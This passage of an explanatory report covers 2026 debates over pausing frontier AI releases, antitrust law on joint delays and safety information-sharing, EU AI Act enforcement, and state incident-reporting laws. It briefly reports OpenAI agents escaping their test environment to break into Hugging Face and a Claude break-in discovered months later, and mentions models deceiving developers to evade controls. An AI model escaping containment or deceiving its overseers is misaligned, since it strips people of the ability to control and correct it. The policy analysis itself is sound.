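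Delaying a release need not delay the treatment, since the developer can give medical researchers access while it works on safeguards for everyone else. A pause in training does more harm, because the better model does not exist yet. Amodei replies that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, now that models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were not yet capable enough for that. As a hypothetical example, a delay that causes 100,000 deaths is worth it if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by more than 0.1 percentage points. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over how much a year of safety work lowers that chance, which nobody has measured.

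Delay can also leave defenders without tools they need. Fudan University reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, and in June expanded access to about 150 in more than 15 countries. Most hospitals, small software companies and volunteer maintainers were not included. If attackers got a comparable model first, the restriction would leave those defenders worse off. But a general release would give attackers the model on the same day as defenders. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that attackers generally have the advantage, because defences take time even when AI helps design them. For example, AI might speed up work on a vaccine, but many people could die before it was ready. Both points favour widening access to defenders quickly, and the restriction on Mythos Preview looks hardest to justify in the first two months,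 when so few organisations had it.

Open-weight models limit how long any delay is useful. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models. If the gap is six months, a developer that holds a model back for nine months gets at most six months of protection, because criminals can then download an equally capable open model and remove its safeguards. Similarly, in 2019, two graduates published a model the size of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI withheld the original.

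However, closed developers can affect the length of the gap. Some open-weight developers may train on the outputs of closed models, so withholding a closed model gives them less to copy. Willison quotes Amodei's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which would also lengthen the gap. Even a few months are useful if maintainers spend them fixing the flaws the model has found. But a delay that relies on the gap has to be short, and the developer should say beforehand what it expects to finish in that time.

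A similar objection is that if US companies stop and Chinese companies don't, the most capable models may eventually come from developers that the US government can't influence. Anthropic has made this argument itself, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors" catch up. Fudan University in China also doubts that a pause could cover everyone, since start-ups, universities and open-source groups all do AI research. It adds that models would advance by several generations while governments negotiated an agreement.

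Amodei would keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety, so that US companies could slow down without losing their lead. These aims conflict, because a country that can't buy the best chips has less reason to agree to a pause. More modest cooperation has already begun, as the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. A developer can also use its lead to pause for a few weeks and fix a known danger, but the risk of losing that lead is a much stronger objection to an open-ended halt.

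Some critics deny that the danger exists. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, called Anthropic's June essay a "bait and switch" because its evidence came mostly from coding tools that people were still supervising. METR's later finding that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic weakens this criticism, although people were still in charge of the research. Marcus was also arguing about AI that improves itself, whereas Mythos Preview and Astra were delayed because of hacking abilities that their developers had already measured.

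President Trump's objections were broader. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and the campaign against AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Share prices slipped that morning, so investors seemed to take the cost of a slowdown seriously.

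Sam Altman had already answered the point about competition, writing that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere are documented, whatever one thinks of the larger fears. Trump's question about regulation is reasonable. The executives may want rules because they believe their own warnings, or because the rules would hurt their smaller competitors more. Trump's own administration has relied on more specific guardrails than a strong president. It had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June and had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models, and two weeks after his posts Trump signed the accord on audits and internal controls.

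## Competition law on sharing findings and agreeing to delay

An agreement between rivals to hold back their models may be illegal in the United States, even if they have good reasons. US competition law, known as antitrust law, assumes that customers do best when companies compete on price, quality and speed, and companies that agree to delay their releases have stopped competing on speed. Sharing safety findings usually carries much less legal risk, but it can cause legal problems when a finding also shows a rival what a company plans to sell and when.

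### How US law treats agreements between rivals

The central rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement, so a developer that delays a model on its own, as OpenAI did with Astra, hasn't broken it. A competitor may follow with its own delay, as long as each company decides for itself.

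Courts judge most agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Some kinds of agreement are so reliably harmful that courts skip this analysis and treat them as illegal per se, meaning in themselves. For example, two shops that agree on a minimum price lose even if they can show that the price was fair.

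Agreements to limit output usually fall under the per se rule. Felstead points to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, about limits on televised college football, in which the Court grouped output limits with price-fixing. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things, and it struck down the limits under that rule. An AI company could ask for the same treatment, but its argument is weaker because a developer can build a model without help from its rivals.

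Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might view an AI pause more favourably, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A pause could also be much narrower than the engineers' ban, covering only named models for a fixed period. That would help show that the companies had gone no further than necessary, but it wouldn't make safety a benefit that the law recognises.

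Losing an antitrust case is expensive because private plaintiffs can claim three times the harm they suffered. If two developers with 20 million paying subscribers between them held back their models for 60 days, and a jury put the loss at $4 per subscriber, the $80 million in damages would become $240 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from either company. State attorneys general can also sue, even when the federal government has decided not to. A company's lawyers may advise against cooperation that could well survive in court, because defending it might take years.

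### Three cases under present law

No court appears to have ruled on a joint AI pause, so any claim about whether one would be lawful is a prediction. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) analyses the legal risks of both sharing information and restricting output. The difference between the two matters greatly in practice.

In the simplest case, developer A sends developer B a jailbreak that gets models to help with biological weapons. Neither company promises anything about its products, and the prompt contains nothing about prices, customers or plans. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would probably struggle to show any harm, since B's product becomes safer and A's stays on sale. If B delays a launch because of the jailbreak, that is still B's own decision. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange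 jailbreaks under their 2025 agreement. The exchange becomes legally risky if A adds a condition, such as offering to hold its own launch until B has fixed the flaw.

In the second, harder case, A and B exchange unpublished test results for models they have not released. The shared file lists the tests still to be run and the dates of the model snapshots, so B can work out that A is about ten weeks from launch. B had planned to launch in three weeks and now knows it could wait seven more weeks without falling behind A. It might use that time for safety work, but it might also cut its spending or keep the price of its old model high for a little longer.

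US courts usually judge a standalone exchange of information under the rule of reason, but they can also treat it as evidence of a secret agreement, especially if both companies then delay their launches. Reduced pressure on B is good for safety but bad for competition. A and B could lower the legal risk by removing the dates and sending the results only to safety staff. They could also give the results to an outside evaluator, who would tell each company only whether the two models share a problem.

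In the third case, both models fail the same test for help with biological weapons, and A and B agree to delay their release for 60 days. This is an agreement between rivals about when to sell their products, so a court could find it illegal per se without considering the test results.

The companies could change the form of the agreement. Felstead finds little legal risk in the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme and the most in a formal agreement. The version with a shared auditor is easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. But the terms that keep companies to a pause, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement existed. For example, the fine that kept both developers waiting in the earlier game would be strong evidence against them.

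### What companies say the law prevents

The best evidence that the law deters useful cooperation concerns distillation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed large campaigns by Chinese companies to copy their models through distillation. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. A company that sees only its own traffic may struggle to tell copiers from customers, especially if the copiers spread their requests over several companies.

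Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists details that companies could compare, including network origins, patterns of behaviour and coded fingerprints of prompts. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been "fairly conservative" under antitrust law even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". A plausible legal reason for the difference is that companies mostly need to exchange information to identify a copier, but to stop one they might act jointly. They might refuse to serve a customer, which looks like a boycott, or limit how much anyone can use a model, which looks like an output restriction.

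Distillation is also an argument for joint delays. Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. If several US companies had similar new models and all but one limited access to trusted partners, a Chinese developer could distil the one on general sale, and the other companies' delays would do little to protect the US lead. To protect it, they would all have to limit access together.

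It is less clear how much of the companies' caution comes from the law. The Forum's members could benefit from an exemption, and *Just Security*'s article concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation. The article was also written by people who helped shape the bill it recommends. But Meserole's account is specific, and a company has a strong commercial reason to stop others copying its model, so the legal worry is probably real in this case.

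### The withdrawn guidelines

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued guidelines in 2000 on what competitors may do together. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. *Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* (2026), from a free-market think tank, criticises the withdrawal and asks the agencies for guidance specifically on AI safety and security.

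The old guidelines would not have settled whether developers can pause together. They included a safe harbour within which the agencies would normally leave companies alone. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, it covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. The leading AI developers together would probably exceed that share, and the safe harbour never covered agreements that were illegal per se. The withdrawal mainly removed some reassurance about ordinary cooperation, such as joint testing.

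In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. ICLE asked them to restore the 20% zone and add a 25% one for joint research. The Mercatus Center wanted more certainty about coordination on standards and safety testing. The agencies do not appear to have published any AI guidance since then.

A company can also ask for an opinion on a particular plan, through a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. Replies often take months, so an answer about a 60-day pause could arrive after the pause ended. Another law reduces the risk for joint research that companies register with the government, but an article in *Just Security* argues that it rarely suits AI security work, which moves too quickly for formal contracts.

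Guidance has a more basic limit, because it describes what federal agencies intend to do but doesn't stop customers or states from suing. Cybersecurity companies faced the same problem. In April 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an explicit exemption in December 2015. The exemption may not have made much more conduct legal, but it made the law far clearer. In a March 2026 article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested either renewed guidance committing the agencies to judge good-faith AI safety research under the rule of reason, or a law modelled on the cybersecurity exemption.

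### The Schiff–Banks bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced such a bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, on 23 July 2026. It is S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House, where Bob Latta and George Whitesides lead it. The bill goes further than the cybersecurity law because it would protect agreements to delay AI as well as exchanges of information.

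The bill covers six risks, and they can arise at any stage from development to use:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI gives substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
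4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or greatly helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four.
6. Someone could gain unauthorised access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of one of the other five or acting for one of the four countries.

The Hugging Face breach would fit the fourth item, since OpenAI's agents got out of the environment meant to contain them. The list leaves out sycophancy, made-up facts and most everyday harms to users. Companies could still share findings about those, but only under ordinary antitrust law.

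The sharing clause lets two or more organisations exchange information or help about a covered risk. A second clause lets them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. The conditions differ:

| Condition | Sharing information or help | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose is to deal with a covered risk | Required | Required |
| Written notice to the Justice Department beforehand | Not required | Required |
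| Controls on how recipients use what they receive | Required | Required only if someone receives information or help |
| Explicit warning that price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information stay illegal | Included | Not included |
| Time limit | None | None |

The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but it does not have to say what would end the delay. The companies do not need permission, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could stop work the same day. The Justice Department must keep the notice from the public, which makes sense if it describes a flaw that criminals could use. But customers might then never learn that two companies had agreed to withhold a product.

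If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" the bill allows. "Exclusive" still allows an "insubstantial part" of other purposes, so one email from a manager who is glad of the extra time to finish a data centre might not matter, but ten such emails probably would.

The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the companies to stop. The bill does not protect them from one if they fail to prove their case, or if the government shows that their conduct will probably increase the covered risks overall. On the second ground, a court could end a delay that the companies had agreed to in good faith, for example because it left hospitals without a tool for finding software flaws. The companies would apparently still owe no damages.

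The most important gap is that the bill's list of forbidden conduct applies only to the sharing clause, not to the delay clause. Schiff's office describes price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as still illegal under the bill, without distinguishing between the two clauses. If A agreed to hold back its biology model and B agreed to hold back its cybersecurity model, both for safety reasons, they would be limiting the release of AI, as the delay clause allows, but also dividing a market between them. The drafters may have left the list out of the delay clause on purpose, because almost any joint delay could look like market allocation or a boycott, so including it might have cancelled the exemption. Ordinary price-fixing would remain illegal, because the companies would still have to prove their purpose. But a court would have to decide from A and B's motives whether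 their deal was a safety measure, without an explicit rule to help it.

The text requires advance notice only before a joint delay or limitation, although Schiff's office describes it as necessary before "any coordinated action". Two companies could therefore work together on blocking attackers without telling the government, if a court counted that work as "assistance" rather than a limit on use.

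### The same cases under the bill

Help with biological weapons is a covered risk under the bill, so A could send B the jailbreak prompt without notifying anyone. B would have to use it only for security work and set up reasonable controls, such as limiting who can open the file. The exchange is probably legal already, so the bill would mainly save the lawyers' time.

The exchange of unpublished results would be only partly protected. A's scores on a biological weapons test relate to a covered risk, but B doesn't need A's launch date to interpret them. If A sends the date as well, a plaintiff can argue that a substantial part of the exchange had another purpose. B also has to stop its product managers from using the results to plan prices or marketing. Whether B could use them to decide on a later launch is less clear. It probably could if it waits in order to fix a dangerous model, because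 that reduces a covered risk, but waiting because it has learned that A isn't ready does not reduce one.

The bill would make the most difference to the 60-day hold. A and B could write to the Justice Department, name the test that both models failed and begin the hold that day. A subscriber who sued would lose if the companies proved their good faith and purpose. Under present law, the court might refuse to consider their reasons. Although the bill doesn't require it, A and B should write down the test result, the planned fix and the condition for resuming before they agree to anything, to make that proof easier.

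A US exemption would not protect companies that also sell their models in Europe from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but has a written exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress. To qualify, an agreement must give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only restrictions that are indispensable, and not eliminate competition.

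### What became of the bill

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Its supporters also tried a faster route through the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption survived later negotiations. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

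The sponsors had presented their bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation, which the Trump administration had promised in April to help companies resist. By September, the public debate was about whether AI companies should be allowed to slow down together, and this shift did not help the bill. A bill with only the sharing clause might have advanced more easily.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

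On 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue the companies agreed to slow development, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

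The alleged agreement took place almost entirely in public. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day he published it. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the July letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to slow development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

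They will probably struggle to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must allege more than similar behaviour by competitors, because companies often react alike to the same events. Four executives can publicly like an idea without agreeing how much to slow down, for how long or with which models. Amodei had also asked the government to permit such conversations, which would have been odd if the companies had already reached a deal. As for the July letter, US law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government.

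The harm will also be hard to prove. OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models by November, so its subscribers kept getting better products. The subscribers would have to show that even better ones would have arrived without the alleged deal. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because the companies have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages. The Schiff–Banks bill would not have blocked this one, because it protects joint delays only with prior notice to the Justice Department and expressly preserves private claims over conduct outside that exemption.

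### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill include Google and the campaign group Encode AI. Their argument is strongest for joint delays, where the per se rule could prevent a court from considering safety. It is also fairly strong for urgent exchanges, because a researcher who finds a serious flaw can't wait months for a legal opinion.

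Others think current law leaves developers enough room to cooperate. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work on safety, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers can already choose between several routes that differ in legal protection and oversight. The Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks, which supports this view. But Altman was talking about public confidence in AI safety, which developers can build through common standards and audits. He did not say that they could lawfully agree to hold back their models for 60 days, so he and Amodei may disagree less than it seems.

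Most of the antitrust specialists that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) consulted in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned about industries that had set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can amend their guidance. The same expert worried that if safety could excuse harm to competition, companies would soon ask courts to accept other social goals as excuses too.

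The Chamber, a business lobby, published selected answers without saying how many experts took part, so its poll is more useful for learning the arguments than for judging how many experts hold each view. Guidance can't prevent private lawsuits like the one in September, and none of the published answers discusses them.

The most hostile critics think the companies want protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that in his personal view "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that regulation could keep new companies out and that the exemption would then let the established ones stop competing. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'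 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call it "a ruse". The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Ferguson's argument is stronger against joint standards than against joint delays. A start-up may not be able to afford to follow expensive safety rules that the largest developers write for everyone, but it gets time to catch up if those developers only delay their own models. A delay can still protect whichever company is ahead. If A sells the best model and B is about to release a better one, a 60-day hold gives A two more months with the best model on the market. The Justice Department would need to ask who gains from the timing, and the bill does not require companies to include that in their notice.

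Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation and opposes a general antitrust exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Obeying such a law is not a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

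## What governments can require or stop

No law in force in the United States requires developers to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold, which is the rule Felstead wants. The European Union comes closest, because the European Commission can tell a company to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. California already requires developers to report certain serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, but none of the three states can block a release. The US federal government has no general law on frontier models, but its export controls led Anthropic to take two frontier models offline soon after their launch in June 2026.

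### What developers must report in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The detailed rules are in a voluntary code of practice, but a company that doesn't sign it has to satisfy the Act some other way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's safety rules, requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

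Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. As under the Seoul promise, each company sets its own risk levels and decides whether its model is within them. But the company must leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail, and justify its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

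The company explains in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

The company normally has to send the report by the time the model goes on sale. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore not see the full evidence until three weeks after customers get the model. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch.

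Deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when a company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

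A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident works only if the company looks for incidents. Anthropic did not find the records of Claude's January 2026 break-in until August, and a company that searched its records less thoroughly would have had nothing to report.

EU law requires the AI Office to keep Model Reports and incident reports confidential, so other developers don't see them. Companies publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove security details and sensitive commercial information. But findings could still reach competitors under the code. When identifying risks, signatories must consider any relevant information the AI Office sends them. They must also update a Model Report if an incident or near miss involving a "similar model", which can be a competitor's, seriously undermines their case that the risks are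 acceptable.

The AI Office could therefore learn of a flaw from one company and warn the others, which would have to take the warning into account. But the chapter doesn't require the Office to warn them, so a company may never hear about a competitor's incident or be able to respond to it.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can start by asking a company for documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings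 Implementing Act*, which contains the practical rules, took effect on 10 August.

Article 93 contains the power closest to a compulsory pause. The Commission may request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the company intentionally or negligently fails to comply, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

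The Commission is better placed to remove a model from sale than to stop its launch. Its power to restrict a model's availability might cover a model that is not yet on sale, but it would need evidence of the danger first, and the Model Report usually arrives at launch. Requiring companies to send the report two weeks before launch would help, and it would be a fairly small change because the code already sets that deadline for finalising the safety framework.

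### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began with requests for information. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the first requests in an interview without naming the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins by their models.

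Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked about security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel has 60 independent experts and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and an alert can lead to an evaluation under Article 92.

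By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Because the break-ins happened during tests, lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Stanciuc reports a counterargument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. OpenAI's position may also be weaker than it first appears, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on general sale when it broke into Hugging Face. The exemption may still protect the work on the unreleased model that took part.

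If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission will have no power to act on some of the year's most serious incidents. Under the code, companies are meant to manage risks throughout development, but the code is voluntary and can't widen the scope of the Act that the Commission enforces.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a model, and can do so in a system card.

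A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

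The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

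The Hugging Face breach probably didn't qualify under the first three categories, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, but a lawyer could argue that they exploited a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The EU's deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack by a model is five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

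New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses much of the same language. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

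A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text before it took effect and replaced it with rules on transparency and reporting.

Illinois became the third state to act when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as close to those in the other two states' laws, so it probably has the same gap for incidents without injuries. Developers will have 72 hours to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes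 AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, and the company must publish a redacted report. The audits could expose a developer that ignores its own framework, but they don't directly establish whether a new model is safe to release.

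| | Deadline for incident reports | Who receives them | What other developers can see | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Public summaries, with removals | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority for imminent danger | System cards and, from 2027, a yearly anonymised report | None |
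| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, plus law enforcement or a safety agency for imminent danger | System cards and, from 2028, an anonymised report | None |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Transparency reports and redacted audits | None |

State law can still influence a release by holding a company to its own promises. A large developer in California that breaks its published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could sue if Anthropic released a model that its policy said it "will delay", but would have a much harder time suing over a promise that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. They can also weaken a framework,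 as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Developers would probably worry more about bad publicity.

### Why reports do not reach rivals

In the earlier example, a red-teamer at developer A found a biological jailbreak before anyone was harmed. Neither California's law nor New York's would require A to report it, because it isn't a critical safety incident. If A had signed the EU code, it might have to update its Model Report, but that report goes only to the AI Office. Developer B, which has the same flaw, would hear about it only if A told B directly or published the finding.

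If someone used the jailbreak in an attack that killed 60 people, A would have to report it to California, but the report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. B couldn't use that information to test its own model even if it saw the report, which is exempt from public records requests. The state may share the report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention other developers. They would get the yearly report, which combines incidents and leaves out company names.

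Keeping a working attack confidential is sensible, but regulators could still promptly warn developers about the type of attack and tell them what to test. New York may be able to do this without a new law, because its office can write rules on further reporting or publication, including of information that comes out after an incident.

### Testing by government institutes

Government testing institutes learn more than they would from the incident reports because they test the models themselves, but they depend on developers for early access. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

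The American and British institutes used such access to test OpenAI's o1 jointly that December, but their results didn't clearly show whether it was better at hacking than earlier models. NIST reports that the US institute, with help from experts at the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them, while the best earlier model tested solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately. On its apprentice-level tasks, o1 solved 36% and the best earlier model 46%, though differences this small may be within the margin of error in both sets of tests.

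The version the institutes tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They built workarounds, but NIST cautioned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. Testing an early version leaves more time to respond to the results, but it may not show what the finished model can do.

The UK AI Security Institute still tests models in much this way, covering both ability, as with o1, and behaviour, as in its simulated hacking test of GPT-6 Astra. It can give its findings to the developer before launch, publish them or keep them private. But it can't require a company to hand over an unreleased model, fix a flaw or delay a release. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code noted that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". A developer that refused it access could launch anyway, and the institute could then test only what the public can use.

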